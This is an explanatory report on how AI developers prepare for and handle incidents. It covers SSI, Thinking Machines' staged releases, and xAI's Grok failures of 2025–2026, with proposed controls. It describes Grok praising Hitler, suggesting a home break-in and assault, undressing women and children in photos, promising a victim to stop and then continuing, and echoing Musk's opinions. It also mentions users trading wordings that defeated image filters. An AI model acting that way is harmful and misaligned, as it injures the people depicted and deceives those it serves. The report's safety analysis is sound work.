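Sutskever made the case for delaying a release in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, while a laboratory that stays out can concentrate on research and emerge when it is ready. It also avoids devoting computing power to serving users, hiring a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and assigning researchers to product features. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and Sutskever argued that without a product to support, it had nearly as much for research as far richer competitors. Patel was doubtful, citing public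 estimates that a company like OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. A company without users presumably also saves the expense of content reviewers.

Nvidia, the chip designer, reportedly invested about $5 billion in SSI in July 2026, bringing its total funding to $8 billion by The Economist's count. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that figure and places SSI among 29 research-first laboratories founded over two years, fewer than 35 per cent of which had released anything commercial. SSI's delay in releasing a product is therefore less unusual than Anthropic's was in 2022. SSI's staff is small, with more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* in Globes, an Israeli business newspaper.

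Outsiders have almost no evidence for judging SSI's safety capacity. *Ilya新模型要来了？*, a late August 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, described two years without any public research and a website that had long held little but a short mission statement and job listings. That leaves no test results, safety framework or count of safety staff to examine. Nvidia saw some of the research before investing, but it expects to sell SSI its chips, so it is hardly an independent reviewer of SSI's safety.

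SSI may be close to releasing its first model. Gavin Baker, whose firm has invested in SSI, said in August 2026 that the company planned to launch the model that month. Globes reported that some investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. No launch had been reported by the end of August, and Singh's article, published in October, mentions no SSI model.

Sutskever has at least partly changed his view on gradual release. When Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because there is great value in powerful AI being out in the world where people can see it. Later in the interview he said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might affect SSI's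 plans. He thinks that even people who work on AI find it hard to imagine much more powerful systems, and that showing them one conveys more than any essay.

SSI's public description of itself had not changed by the following summer. The joint press release on the Nvidia deal, SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), calls it a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product. That description is in the standard paragraph at the foot of the release, which is weak evidence of what SSI's chief executive now thinks. Releasing an intermediate model would show that SSI had changed its approach.

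Sutskever also said he imagines that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He compared the system he envisions to a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager and quick but still ignorant, who would learn each job by doing it. Globes reported rumours that SSI's model can update its own parameters while reading a document, and cited experts who thought this should make it safer.

It would also make ordinary safety measures harder to use. Testers examine a model before release, but a model that keeps learning will change afterwards, and two customers' copies may diverge. A rollback would erase everything the model had learned since the earlier version, useful or harmful, and engineers would first have to work out when the harmful learning began. If the rumours are right, SSI may need better incident response at launch than an ordinary chatbot company does.

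### Thinking Machines Lab and staged release

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. That October, the company launched its first product, Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. The hedge fund Bridgewater used Tinker to adapt Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines launches an open-weight AI model* (2026). The company could thus gain experience with professional customers before it was responsible for a model of its own.

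Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, on purpose or by accident. The danger may be in the customer's training data, which a filter on a chatbot's answers would not catch, so it matters a good deal who the customers are. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* points out that organisations could be responsible for the safety of their own versions. Thinking Machines runs Tinker itself, so it can in principle inspect a training job or suspend an account.

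On 15 July 2026, it gave up that control over part of its work by releasing Inkling, its first general-purpose model, with open weights. It published a model card with the model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) acknowledges that the model was not the strongest available, open or closed. On 31 July, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) set out the company's general approach, which is to ask whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, for instance whether defenders have had time to prepare, and then to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. The post acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible. It was published 16 days after Inkling's weights, but it also describes how the company had assessed the model.

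The next release followed the stages more visibly. In early November 2026 Thinking Machines offered Inkling 2 Small through Tinker with closed weights, and said it intended to publish the weights the following week, once outsiders had finished safety testing and red teaming. ANI's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the company also listed faults, including heightened sensitivity to requests about mental health and user safety. Until it publishes the weights, the company can still withdraw the model if the testers find a serious fault. But a week is little time to repair one, and by naming the week in advance the company implied that it did not expect any. Customers could also use the model before the outside tests were complete.

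Thinking Machines had about 200 staff by July 2026, after a wave of departures earlier in the year, including two co-founders who left for OpenAI in January. The total does not show how many people work on safety.

| | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | early 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 |
| First product | Claude, March 2023 | none reported by October 2026 | Tinker, October 2025 |
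| First public model of its own | Claude, March 2023 | none reported by October 2026 | Inkling, July 2026 |
| Early headcount | about 50 (summer 2022) | more than 50 (August 2026) | about 200 (July 2026) |
| First published safety rules | September 2023 | none on its website as described in August 2026 | approach to open weights, July 2026 |

### Whether a developer can learn incident response without users

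Patel gave Sutskever an argument against a long delay. Patel could think of no other engineering discipline where people had made a product safer mainly by thinking about how to do so. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, largely because people used them, noticed the failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why very capable AI should be different.

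OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports him, since the company began testing for sycophancy only after users complained. A drill can show whether engineers can restore an old model within 12 hours, but whoever writes the drill has to think of the failure first.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. Manufacturers test aircraft at length before they carry passengers, and after a crash an airline can ground the rest of its fleet. A developer cannot recall open weights, and a superintelligent system that went wrong might resist correction. Learning from deployment works when failures are easy to see and small enough to repair. This is a good reason to release weak models early, but a poor one for releasing a dangerous model. Sutskever changed his mind for different reasons. He wants the public to see what AI can do, and he expects the AI to learn its work on the job, but neither gives the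 company's staff practice in handling incidents.

Delaying a release also leaves some people at risk, because a laboratory still runs its unreleased models. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's breaches both happened during tests. If SSI gives a powerful unreleased model access to software tools, it needs incident response, including monitoring, someone on call and a way to warn outside victims. It doesn't need content reviewers for the public until it has public users. SSI has little more than 50 employees, so a round-the-clock roster of more than four people would be a noticeable share of the company.

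Anthropic's history only partly supports either side. It did much of its early safety research without public users, which is evidence that a developer can build up alignment staff and testing before a release. It introduced its safety framework after the release, when it had customers and a competitor. Yet by 2026, after both the delay and three years of public use, the company still wasn't monitoring its own tests closely enough and took months to notice breaches in them.

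These three cases are a weak basis for generalising. Former senior OpenAI staff led all three companies, and their reputations attracted money and experienced colleagues that most founders could not. Anthropic also differed in purpose, as much as in timing, from a faster newcomer such as xAI, which released Grok eight months after its founding. If Anthropic has the better safety record, the founders' priorities could explain both the record and the delay, and the delay itself may have contributed little. SSI has not released a model, so it has no record to compare. When it does release one, its staff will have had more than two years to prepare but no practice with public users, so the speed of their response to the first serious fault will be better evidence about delay than anything available now.

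## Grok's text incidents of 2025 and how xAI repaired them

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its chatbot Grok in November 2023, eight months after its founding, and treated early release as a way to improve the product. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) describes Grok as "a very early beta product", the best the company could do with two months of training, and asks users to help make it better. At first only a limited number of people in the United States could try it. The post advertised Grok's readiness to answer "spicy questions" that most other systems rejected, and mentioned safeguards against catastrophic misuse only as future work. xAI's small team had made more progress with its hardware. By its own account, it had built systems that immediately identified every type of failure during training and handled it automatically.

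Grok's mistakes were unusually visible because anyone reading a thread on the social network X could see its replies, whereas usually only one person sees a private chatbot's bad answer. *Asking Grok* (2026) dates Grok's integration into X to 7 March 2025 and analyses 169,137 of the public replies it had posted there by 28 May. By May 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, also owned X, according to CNBC Africa.

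### Why one line can change so many answers

Each time someone asks Grok a question, xAI's software combines the system prompt, which contains the model's instructions, with the post or thread, any search results and the question itself. The model then writes a continuation of that text. The software includes the system prompt every time because the model doesn't retain instructions between conversations. Every request uses the same stored prompt, so an edit affects all users from their next question onwards, and nobody has to retrain the model or install an update. xAI can therefore change a chatbot used by millions quickly and with little effort, but a bad edit can also easily break it.

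A prompt edit can also change answers its author was not thinking about. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. By 11 July 2025, the answers to more than half had moved to the right. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) adds that the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. A business version without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers.

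Musk himself sometimes announced changes to Grok. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk* (2025).

### Unapproved edits in February and May

On the weekend of 22 and 23 February 2025, less than a week after xAI released Grok 3, X users asked the model who spread the most misinformation. Its visible reasoning referred to an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". One user posted the text on X and said it came from the part of the prompt on search results (Latin Times, 2025). TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once, but by Sunday morning Grok was mentioning Trump again (*Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored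 unflattering mentions of Trump*, 2025).

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. According to Fortune (2025), he told X users that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that this person had come from OpenAI and not yet absorbed xAI's culture. In another post, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he said he wished the employee had talked to him first. A company with basic change control enforces this kind of consultation with software that rejects an edit until a second person approves it.

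Babuschkin said xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and Euronews (2025) later confirmed that the instruction was gone. Nobody outside the company knows when the employee added it, or therefore how long it was in use. In a post he has since deleted, Babuschkin also argued that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. Users did catch this edit by reading the prompt, but only after it had started affecting Grok's answers. In the posts quoted in these reports, Babuschkin did not promise any new control.

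The second edit went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. Grok began answering unrelated questions on X, about subjects such as baseball, video games and HBO Max, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted and that courts and human rights groups dispute. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same kind of answer when she sent Grok a photograph from a dog show. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), she said the answers were so alike that someone must have hard-coded them and then made a mistake that caused them to appear too often.

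Grok's "white genocide" replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many of them were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then published its explanation late on Thursday. That was no more than about 43 hours after the edit, judging by the time stamp on Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

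xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces in full, blames an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the reply bot on X. Someone had circumvented the company's existing review process. xAI did not identify the person, publish the added text or explain how the edit had got past review. Grok itself blamed "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's account of its own company is not evidence.

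### The antisemitic posts of July

Two changes preceded the July incident, and xAI blamed only the second. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, the company added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if they were well substantiated. Nothing suggests that this edit was unauthorised.

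xAI said the second change, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, was accidental. An update to code that fed the reply bot brought back a set of old instructions. These included a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directions to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

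The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and sexually assaulting him, Jewish Insider reported. Grok made some of its Nazi references without prompting from users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI disabled the reply bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, so at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. It also removed the politically incorrect directive that day, began deleting posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Late on 11 July it apologised and published its explanation. By then it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it promised to publish the new prompt.

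| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty change | instruction to ignore certain sources on Musk and Trump | instruction to give a specific answer on a political topic | old instructions restored by a code update |
| Who made it | one employee, without approval | an unnamed person who bypassed review | unnamed; xAI called the update unintended |
| Time live | unknown | a few hours, by press accounts | 16 hours |
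| Who noticed | X users | X users | X users; xAI says it also saw the problem that morning |
| What xAI switched off | the instruction | the instruction | the reply bot, then the old instructions |
| xAI's explanation | the same weekend | within about 43 hours | three days after the shutdown |
| Promised changes | none reported | published prompts, extra checks, 24-hour monitoring | a hate-speech block, restructured code, a newly published prompt |

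### How ordinary controls would have handled the May edit

Software companies have long had ways to stop a bad change from reaching all their users. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls staged release standard practice in software engineering, but finds little formal work on applying it to models whose input data is changing. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) describes the case for treating prompts as production code, with saved versions, tests, logs and quick rollback. Both papers appeared after the May incident, but the engineering practices they describe are older.

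A second reviewer should have been the first barrier to the edit of 14 May. xAI required review, but somebody could evidently change the live prompt without it. The servers should accept a new prompt only if another person has approved it. Engineers still need a way to make urgent repairs without prior approval, but using it should alert a colleague immediately and record who made the change.

Next, the software would have run a fixed set of test questions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running such a set automatically whenever a prompt template changes and comparing the answers with those from the previous version. The wording of the answers may differ, but the new version must not introduce factual errors or weaken refusals. According to Golbeck, the May edit affected answers almost regardless of what people asked, so a few harmless questions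 about sport or television would probably have exposed it before any user saw it.

If the edit had passed the tests, xAI could have given it to a small share of users first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5 to 10 per cent of traffic, with 24 to 48 hours of monitoring before a wider release. At 5 per cent, 19 of every 20 requests that Wednesday morning would still have used the old prompt, and far fewer bad replies would have appeared in public.

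During the trial, an alarm should have compared the two groups of answers. Simple software can detect a sudden rise in mentions of the same anti-apartheid song in threads about baseball and dogs. The alarm would have woken the person on duty, who would have restored the previous prompt without first finding out who had changed it or why. xAI did restore the previous prompt, apparently on the same day, but it learned of the problem from X users.

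These controls do not depend on scarce alignment researchers. Requiring a second approval is routine engineering, and xAI automated its handling of hardware failures within months of its founding. Its owner's desire for fast changes is a more likely obstacle. A company that promises to fix an answer by morning cannot first monitor a new prompt on a small share of traffic for a day or two.

### What became of the May promises

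On 15 May xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems missed. The July failure came less than eight weeks later.

xAI at least partly kept the first promise. It opened a public collection of prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and outsiders used it. By 7:53 a.m. Pacific time on 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, had already reported complaints about the new instructions. But Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, found that the line about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI later blamed, had never appeared in the published prompts.

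The gap in the published prompts led people outside xAI to misidentify the cause. Willison first guessed that the published "politically incorrect" line was at fault, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) made the same connection. Willison later pointed out that xAI was publishing its prompts by hand, and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever the live prompt changed. The gap also limits the New York Times test, if the reporters relied on the published versions to reconstruct Grok's earlier behaviour.

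The second promise is harder to judge. xAI may technically have kept it, since by its account a code update caused the July fault and nobody had edited the prompt by hand. In that case, the new checks covered too little. The model receives the whole assembled text, so a reviewer who reads only the prompt file can miss instructions that other code adds. Automated tests need to run on that assembled text. For a bot that replies on X, they should also include threads full of hateful posts, which would have been the most likely way to expose the July fault before release.

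In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, lawmakers Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) asked xAI whether its evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism and, if so, why it had released the updates anyway. If the evaluations had shown no sign, they were too narrow, at least for July.

The July update went live late in the evening, when the monitoring team should have mattered most. xAI says it observed the bad responses "on the morning of July 8" and began investigating immediately, but it does not give an hour. If its staff noticed at eight o'clock, nine hours had passed since the update, and the bot stayed online for another seven. The nine-hour delay is partly excusable because few people may have seen anything alarming overnight. The seven-hour delay is harder to defend if the monitoring team existed by then, which xAI's explanation does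 not establish. xAI wrote that day that it had acted "since being made aware of the content", which sounds more like a response to complaints than to its own monitoring.

xAI also seems to have spent some of the time on diagnosis. Its engineers ran experiments, including ablations, in which they removed parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. This was useful work, but it could have waited until after a rollback. Restoring the whole system as it had stood before 11 p.m. would have removed the old instructions even if nobody yet knew which lines were responsible.

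### Fast repairs that did not prevent the next failure

xAI took its Grok bot offline within 16 hours in July, while OpenAI needed several days to notice and withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because public praise of Hitler is easier to spot than flattery in private conversations, and disabling one bot is simpler than rolling back a whole model.

xAI's July explanation also deserves some credit. The company gave the time of the update, its duration and the wording it held responsible, all of which was more informative than its May statement. The story is plausible too, since old code returning to use is a familiar software fault. It fits less well with Musk's first explanation, in CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A model that obeys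 users too readily can be manipulated whether or not old instructions return.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told lawmakers that the posts did not come from the underlying language model. In a comment quoted by Willison, the software developer Ian Bicking disagreed, arguing that a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Both could be partly right if the restored instructions triggered the posts but a model with stronger safety training would not have produced them. In that case, removing the old code eliminated the trigger but left the model nearly as vulnerable to other triggers.

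xAI had a worse record on recurrence. Eighty days separated Babuschkin's complaint about an employee who had not asked first from the May edit, which again exposed a way to change the live prompt without approval. Whatever xAI did after February, it had not closed that route. The July fault took a different one, so the May safeguards may have stopped further unapproved edits. Outsiders cannot tell, because an edit that a reviewer blocks leaves no public trace.

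xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a model card, and on 15 July it acknowledged two new faults. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and could pick up the "MechaHitler" meme from the previous week. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI changed the prompts to discourage both behaviors and published the edits, so its disclosure had improved by then.

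On the same day, according to The Decoder, xAI also restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. This was consistent with its finding that other lines had caused the July posts, but it reversed a change the company had made during the emergency a week earlier.

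## Grok's image editing and the limits of content review

In December 2025, xAI added photo-editing tools to X, and within days users were publicly getting Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Grok's text failures earlier that year had come from faulty instructions that xAI could delete, but this failure came from a feature that was working much as xAI had built it. Fixing such a feature doesn't undo the harm, because the images it has already made stay in circulation.

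### Warnings before the launch

Most of what outsiders know about the months before the launch comes from a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The article, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymous. Neither company answered the newspaper's detailed questions.

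Musk left his government post in May 2025 and began spending much of his time at xAI, where he pressed staff to make Grok more popular. He promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to it. xAI had earlier told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By summer it had dropped that rule, according to two people. One person who worked on the image generator said that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them. In June a post on X about the practice got more than 27 million views.

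Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people said these teams also struggled to work out which xAI team to contact, although xAI already owned X. This failure of preparation would have been easy to avoid, since the teams needed only a name and a telephone number. They would have had few people to call in any case, because xAI's own safety team was tiny and three senior safety staff announced their departures in early December. The missing contact was only part of the failure, because the warnings had also gone to managers, who could have delayed the launch.

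### The wave of images and the successive restrictions

The Independent dates the editing feature to 29 December. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body added. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, more than 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine.

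The images spread so fast partly because Grok posted them publicly, as it did its text replies. A user only had to tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask for a change.

X's first response was a warning from its Safety account at the start of January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). By 5 January, xAI was also saying that it was working on a fix (NDTV Profit, *'No Place In Europe'*).

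X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, ten days after the launch. The number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X said nobody would be able to prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It also announced blocks on creating such pictures where they are illegal, and said xAI would do the same in the separate Grok app.

Journalists soon found gaps in the restrictions. Conger and her colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still produced sexual content in private. The Washington Post found that users in the United States could still make the forbidden pictures in the app. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* says Reuters found that Grok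 still sexualised people even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued over explicit pictures of herself. In a clip included in a PBS report by Landers, Cuevas and Craig, she said Grok had confirmed that she did not consent, promised to stop and then produced more. A chatbot can write such a promise without any change to the software that handles the next request, so someone at the company has to add a block.

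Blocks by jurisdiction are also weak because they depend on where the user is, and the person in the photograph may live somewhere else. A British block gives a woman in London little protection if a man in Texas can still alter her picture and post it.

xAI had switched off Grok's reply bot in July 2025, so it evidently knew how to stop the account from posting. In January it left the image tool running and narrowed it in stages. One possible reason is that the tool attracted users. Average daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72 per cent between 1 and 19 January compared with the same days in December, by a market research firm's count reported in the Washington Post, and Musk celebrated its position in the app stores.

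Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He also said that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts gets round this, "we fix the bug immediately". His first statement covers only nude images, but a picture can sexualise a child without showing nudity. Hacking describes some later cases, in which users traded wordings that defeated the filters, but in the first days people got the images by asking for them directly.

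### How a sample of 20,000 became an estimate of 3 million

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. The center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X, counted the sexualised ones and scaled up.

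The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces part of the center's table, which gives 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and an estimated total of 3,002,712. Dividing the second number by the first shows that each sampled image stood for about 231 images on X. The rest is multiplication:

- All sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 65 per cent, and 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million.
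- Sexualised images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5 per cent, and 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300.

Another random sample would have given slightly different counts. For a rare event, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, so about 10 for the 101 images of children. Allowing twice that either way gives a range of 81 to 121 images in the sample, or about 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The larger estimate of 3 million is much more precise, with a margin of only about 30,000 either way.

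Mistakes in classifying the images could affect the estimate more than chance in the sampling. The center used AI to help sort the images, and even a person cannot always tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an altered photograph. If the sorting had wrongly labelled one in every 1,000 of the other images as showing a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. Any images of sexualised children that it missed would make the estimate too low.

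The definition is also broad. The center counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million images may therefore include pictures that adults altered of themselves, and pictures of people who were already wearing swimwear.

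Later accounts have sometimes made the figure sound more certain than it is. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of a range, and the center's category is broader than the legal definition in many countries.

The New York Times reached a lower total by another method. Its reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The two estimates differ in their definitions and in whom they count, but in both, sexualised images made up a large part of what Grok was posting. Musk had sued the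 center in 2023 over earlier research, so a separate newspaper count is useful support for its findings. Both estimates cover only public posts on X and exclude the private output of the app and website.

### How review of generated images works

Suppose a user uploads a colleague's holiday photograph and asks the service to remove the colleague's clothes. The service has several chances to intervene, some before it generates the edited image and some after.

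A request filter checks the prompt and can also check whether the uploaded image shows a real person or a child. It takes little compute because it runs before the model generates anything. It easily catches "undress her", but users will try describing tape, string or wet fabric instead. The model's own instructions also matter. According to Virginia's lawsuit, Grok's published prompts instructed it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. Those instructions may be reasonable for answering a question about school, but they are dangerous in a tool that edits photographs.

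An output classifier then scores the finished picture for nudity, apparent age and resemblance to the upload, and blocks it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier doesn't depend on the wording of the request, it can catch what the first filter missed. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks ordinary beach photographs and paintings. Even a small error rate matters at large scale, since a classifier that caught 99 per cent of 3 million sexualised images would still have let 30,000 through.

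Social networks have long used a different method to detect child abuse images. They compute a digital fingerprint of each upload and compare it with a database of fingerprints from known illegal images. This works well against old pictures that people keep sharing, and good fingerprints survive resizing or recompression. It fails on a newly generated image because that image isn't in the database yet. The original photograph may be an innocent family snapshot, which wouldn't be there either. One of the people who spoke to the Washington Post said X's filters were poorly equipped for this reason. Once a reviewer confirms that a new image is illegal, the service can block copies of it, but the next request produces a different picture with a different fingerprint.

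Cases that the filters cannot settle go to human reviewers. Reports from users and victims come last. After a report, the service should remove the image and its copies, act against the account and, where the law requires it, notify the authorities, but by then other people have seen the picture. One woman who found a sexualised image of herself on 5 January could only post a demand that Grok delete it.

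X's commitments on a different kind of content suggest how long reviewing a report can take. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met those targets, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X took illegal posts down. At its January rate, Grok would have posted almost half a million more images in the 24 hours allowed for an average review.

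The law makes these safeguards hard to test before launch. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told PBS that the law makes no exception for research when the images are illegal, so a developer who tests whether its model can produce child abuse material risks prosecution. She wants legal protection for good-faith testing. This is at most a partial excuse for what happened in January, because xAI could have run written requests through its filter without generating any images, and could have used photos of consenting adults to test whether Grok would undress them.

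### How many reviewers the January volume would need

The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on how many images the automated filters leave for people to check. The example below uses the New York Times's counts of about 489,000 images a day during the surge and 34,600 a day just before it. The other inputs are assumptions. A reviewer takes 30 seconds per image and reviews for six hours, checking 720 images per shift. Each reviewer works five days a week, so filling one position every day takes 1.4 employees. The staff needed is the number of images checked per day, divided by 720 and multiplied by 1.4.

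| Share of images that people check | Staff needed before the surge | Staff needed during the surge |
|---|---|---|
| all | 68 | 951 |
| 65 per cent (the sexualised share in the sample) | 44 | 618 |
| 5 per cent | 4 | 48 |

These numbers leave out holidays, illness, supervisors and second opinions, and a reviewer who needed a minute per image would double them.

A company whose filters handled 95 per cent of cases could have managed with a handful of reviewers at Christmas but would have needed about 50 a week later. No company can recruit and train people that quickly. It has to reduce the volume, tighten the filters until they block many harmless pictures, or turn the feature off until it has enough reviewers. Restricting the tool to paying users reduced the volume, but Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the restriction also made the abuse profitable.

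xAI did have people who looked at Grok's output. Its human data team oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors", who labelled answers and images to improve the model. Some might have moved to content review in an emergency, as product engineers at Anthropic moved to security work in 2026, though they would have needed rules to apply and the authority to remove posts. The shortage of reviewers was therefore partly a decision about what to use people for.

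### Safety hiring after January

After the scandal, xAI tried to recruit more safety staff. The Washington Post found advertisements for several new safety roles, including one to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, and another for a manager to deal with law enforcement.

Five months after the wave, xAI was still recruiting for basic parts of image review. Its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advertisement posted on 1 June, offers $180,000 to $440,000 a year plus equity for a product safety engineer on Imagine, Grok's image and video generator. The engineer would design real-time moderation and detection, build systems to monitor misuse such as deepfakes, and look after safety features through to incident response. The job would include an output classifier and a way to measure its failures. The advertisement doesn't establish that xAI had neither in June,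 since companies also hire people to improve existing systems.

xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations* advertises a post in Bastrop, Texas, leading analysts who act on violations, process appeals and label cases. The job covers both X and Grok, so it would give safety staff on the two products a shared manager. Shifts run from Tuesday to Saturday or from Sunday to Thursday, which together cover the whole week, though the text does not mention nights. The advertisement is undated and now closed. It may be older than the January wave, and closure does not reveal whether anyone took the job. Advertisements are evidence of what a company wanted, and none of these gives the size of the team.

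### Where the investigations stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, about eleven months after the wave of images, none of the three main investigations had publicly reached a finding against X or xAI over them. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines acted much faster, banning Grok in January.

| Authority | Began | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | by early February 2026 | possible breaches of laws on intimate images and child abuse material | no outcome reported |
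| Ofcom, Britain | January 2026 | X's duties to deal with illegal content | evidence gathered, no provisional view by 14 October |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | X's assessment and reduction of the risks from Grok | undecided on 3 December |

Ofcom can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users can report it and how X decides on those reports. In October it was starting to consider whether X had complied. If it thinks X has not, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before it decides, so a final decision was still some way off.

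The investigation has already changed some of what British users can do. Ofcom found that accounts without age checks could reach some pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. After talks with the regulator, the company still blocked images of real people in revealing clothes there, and later blocked pornographic images for users with British internet addresses. Both limits depend on the company's cooperation.

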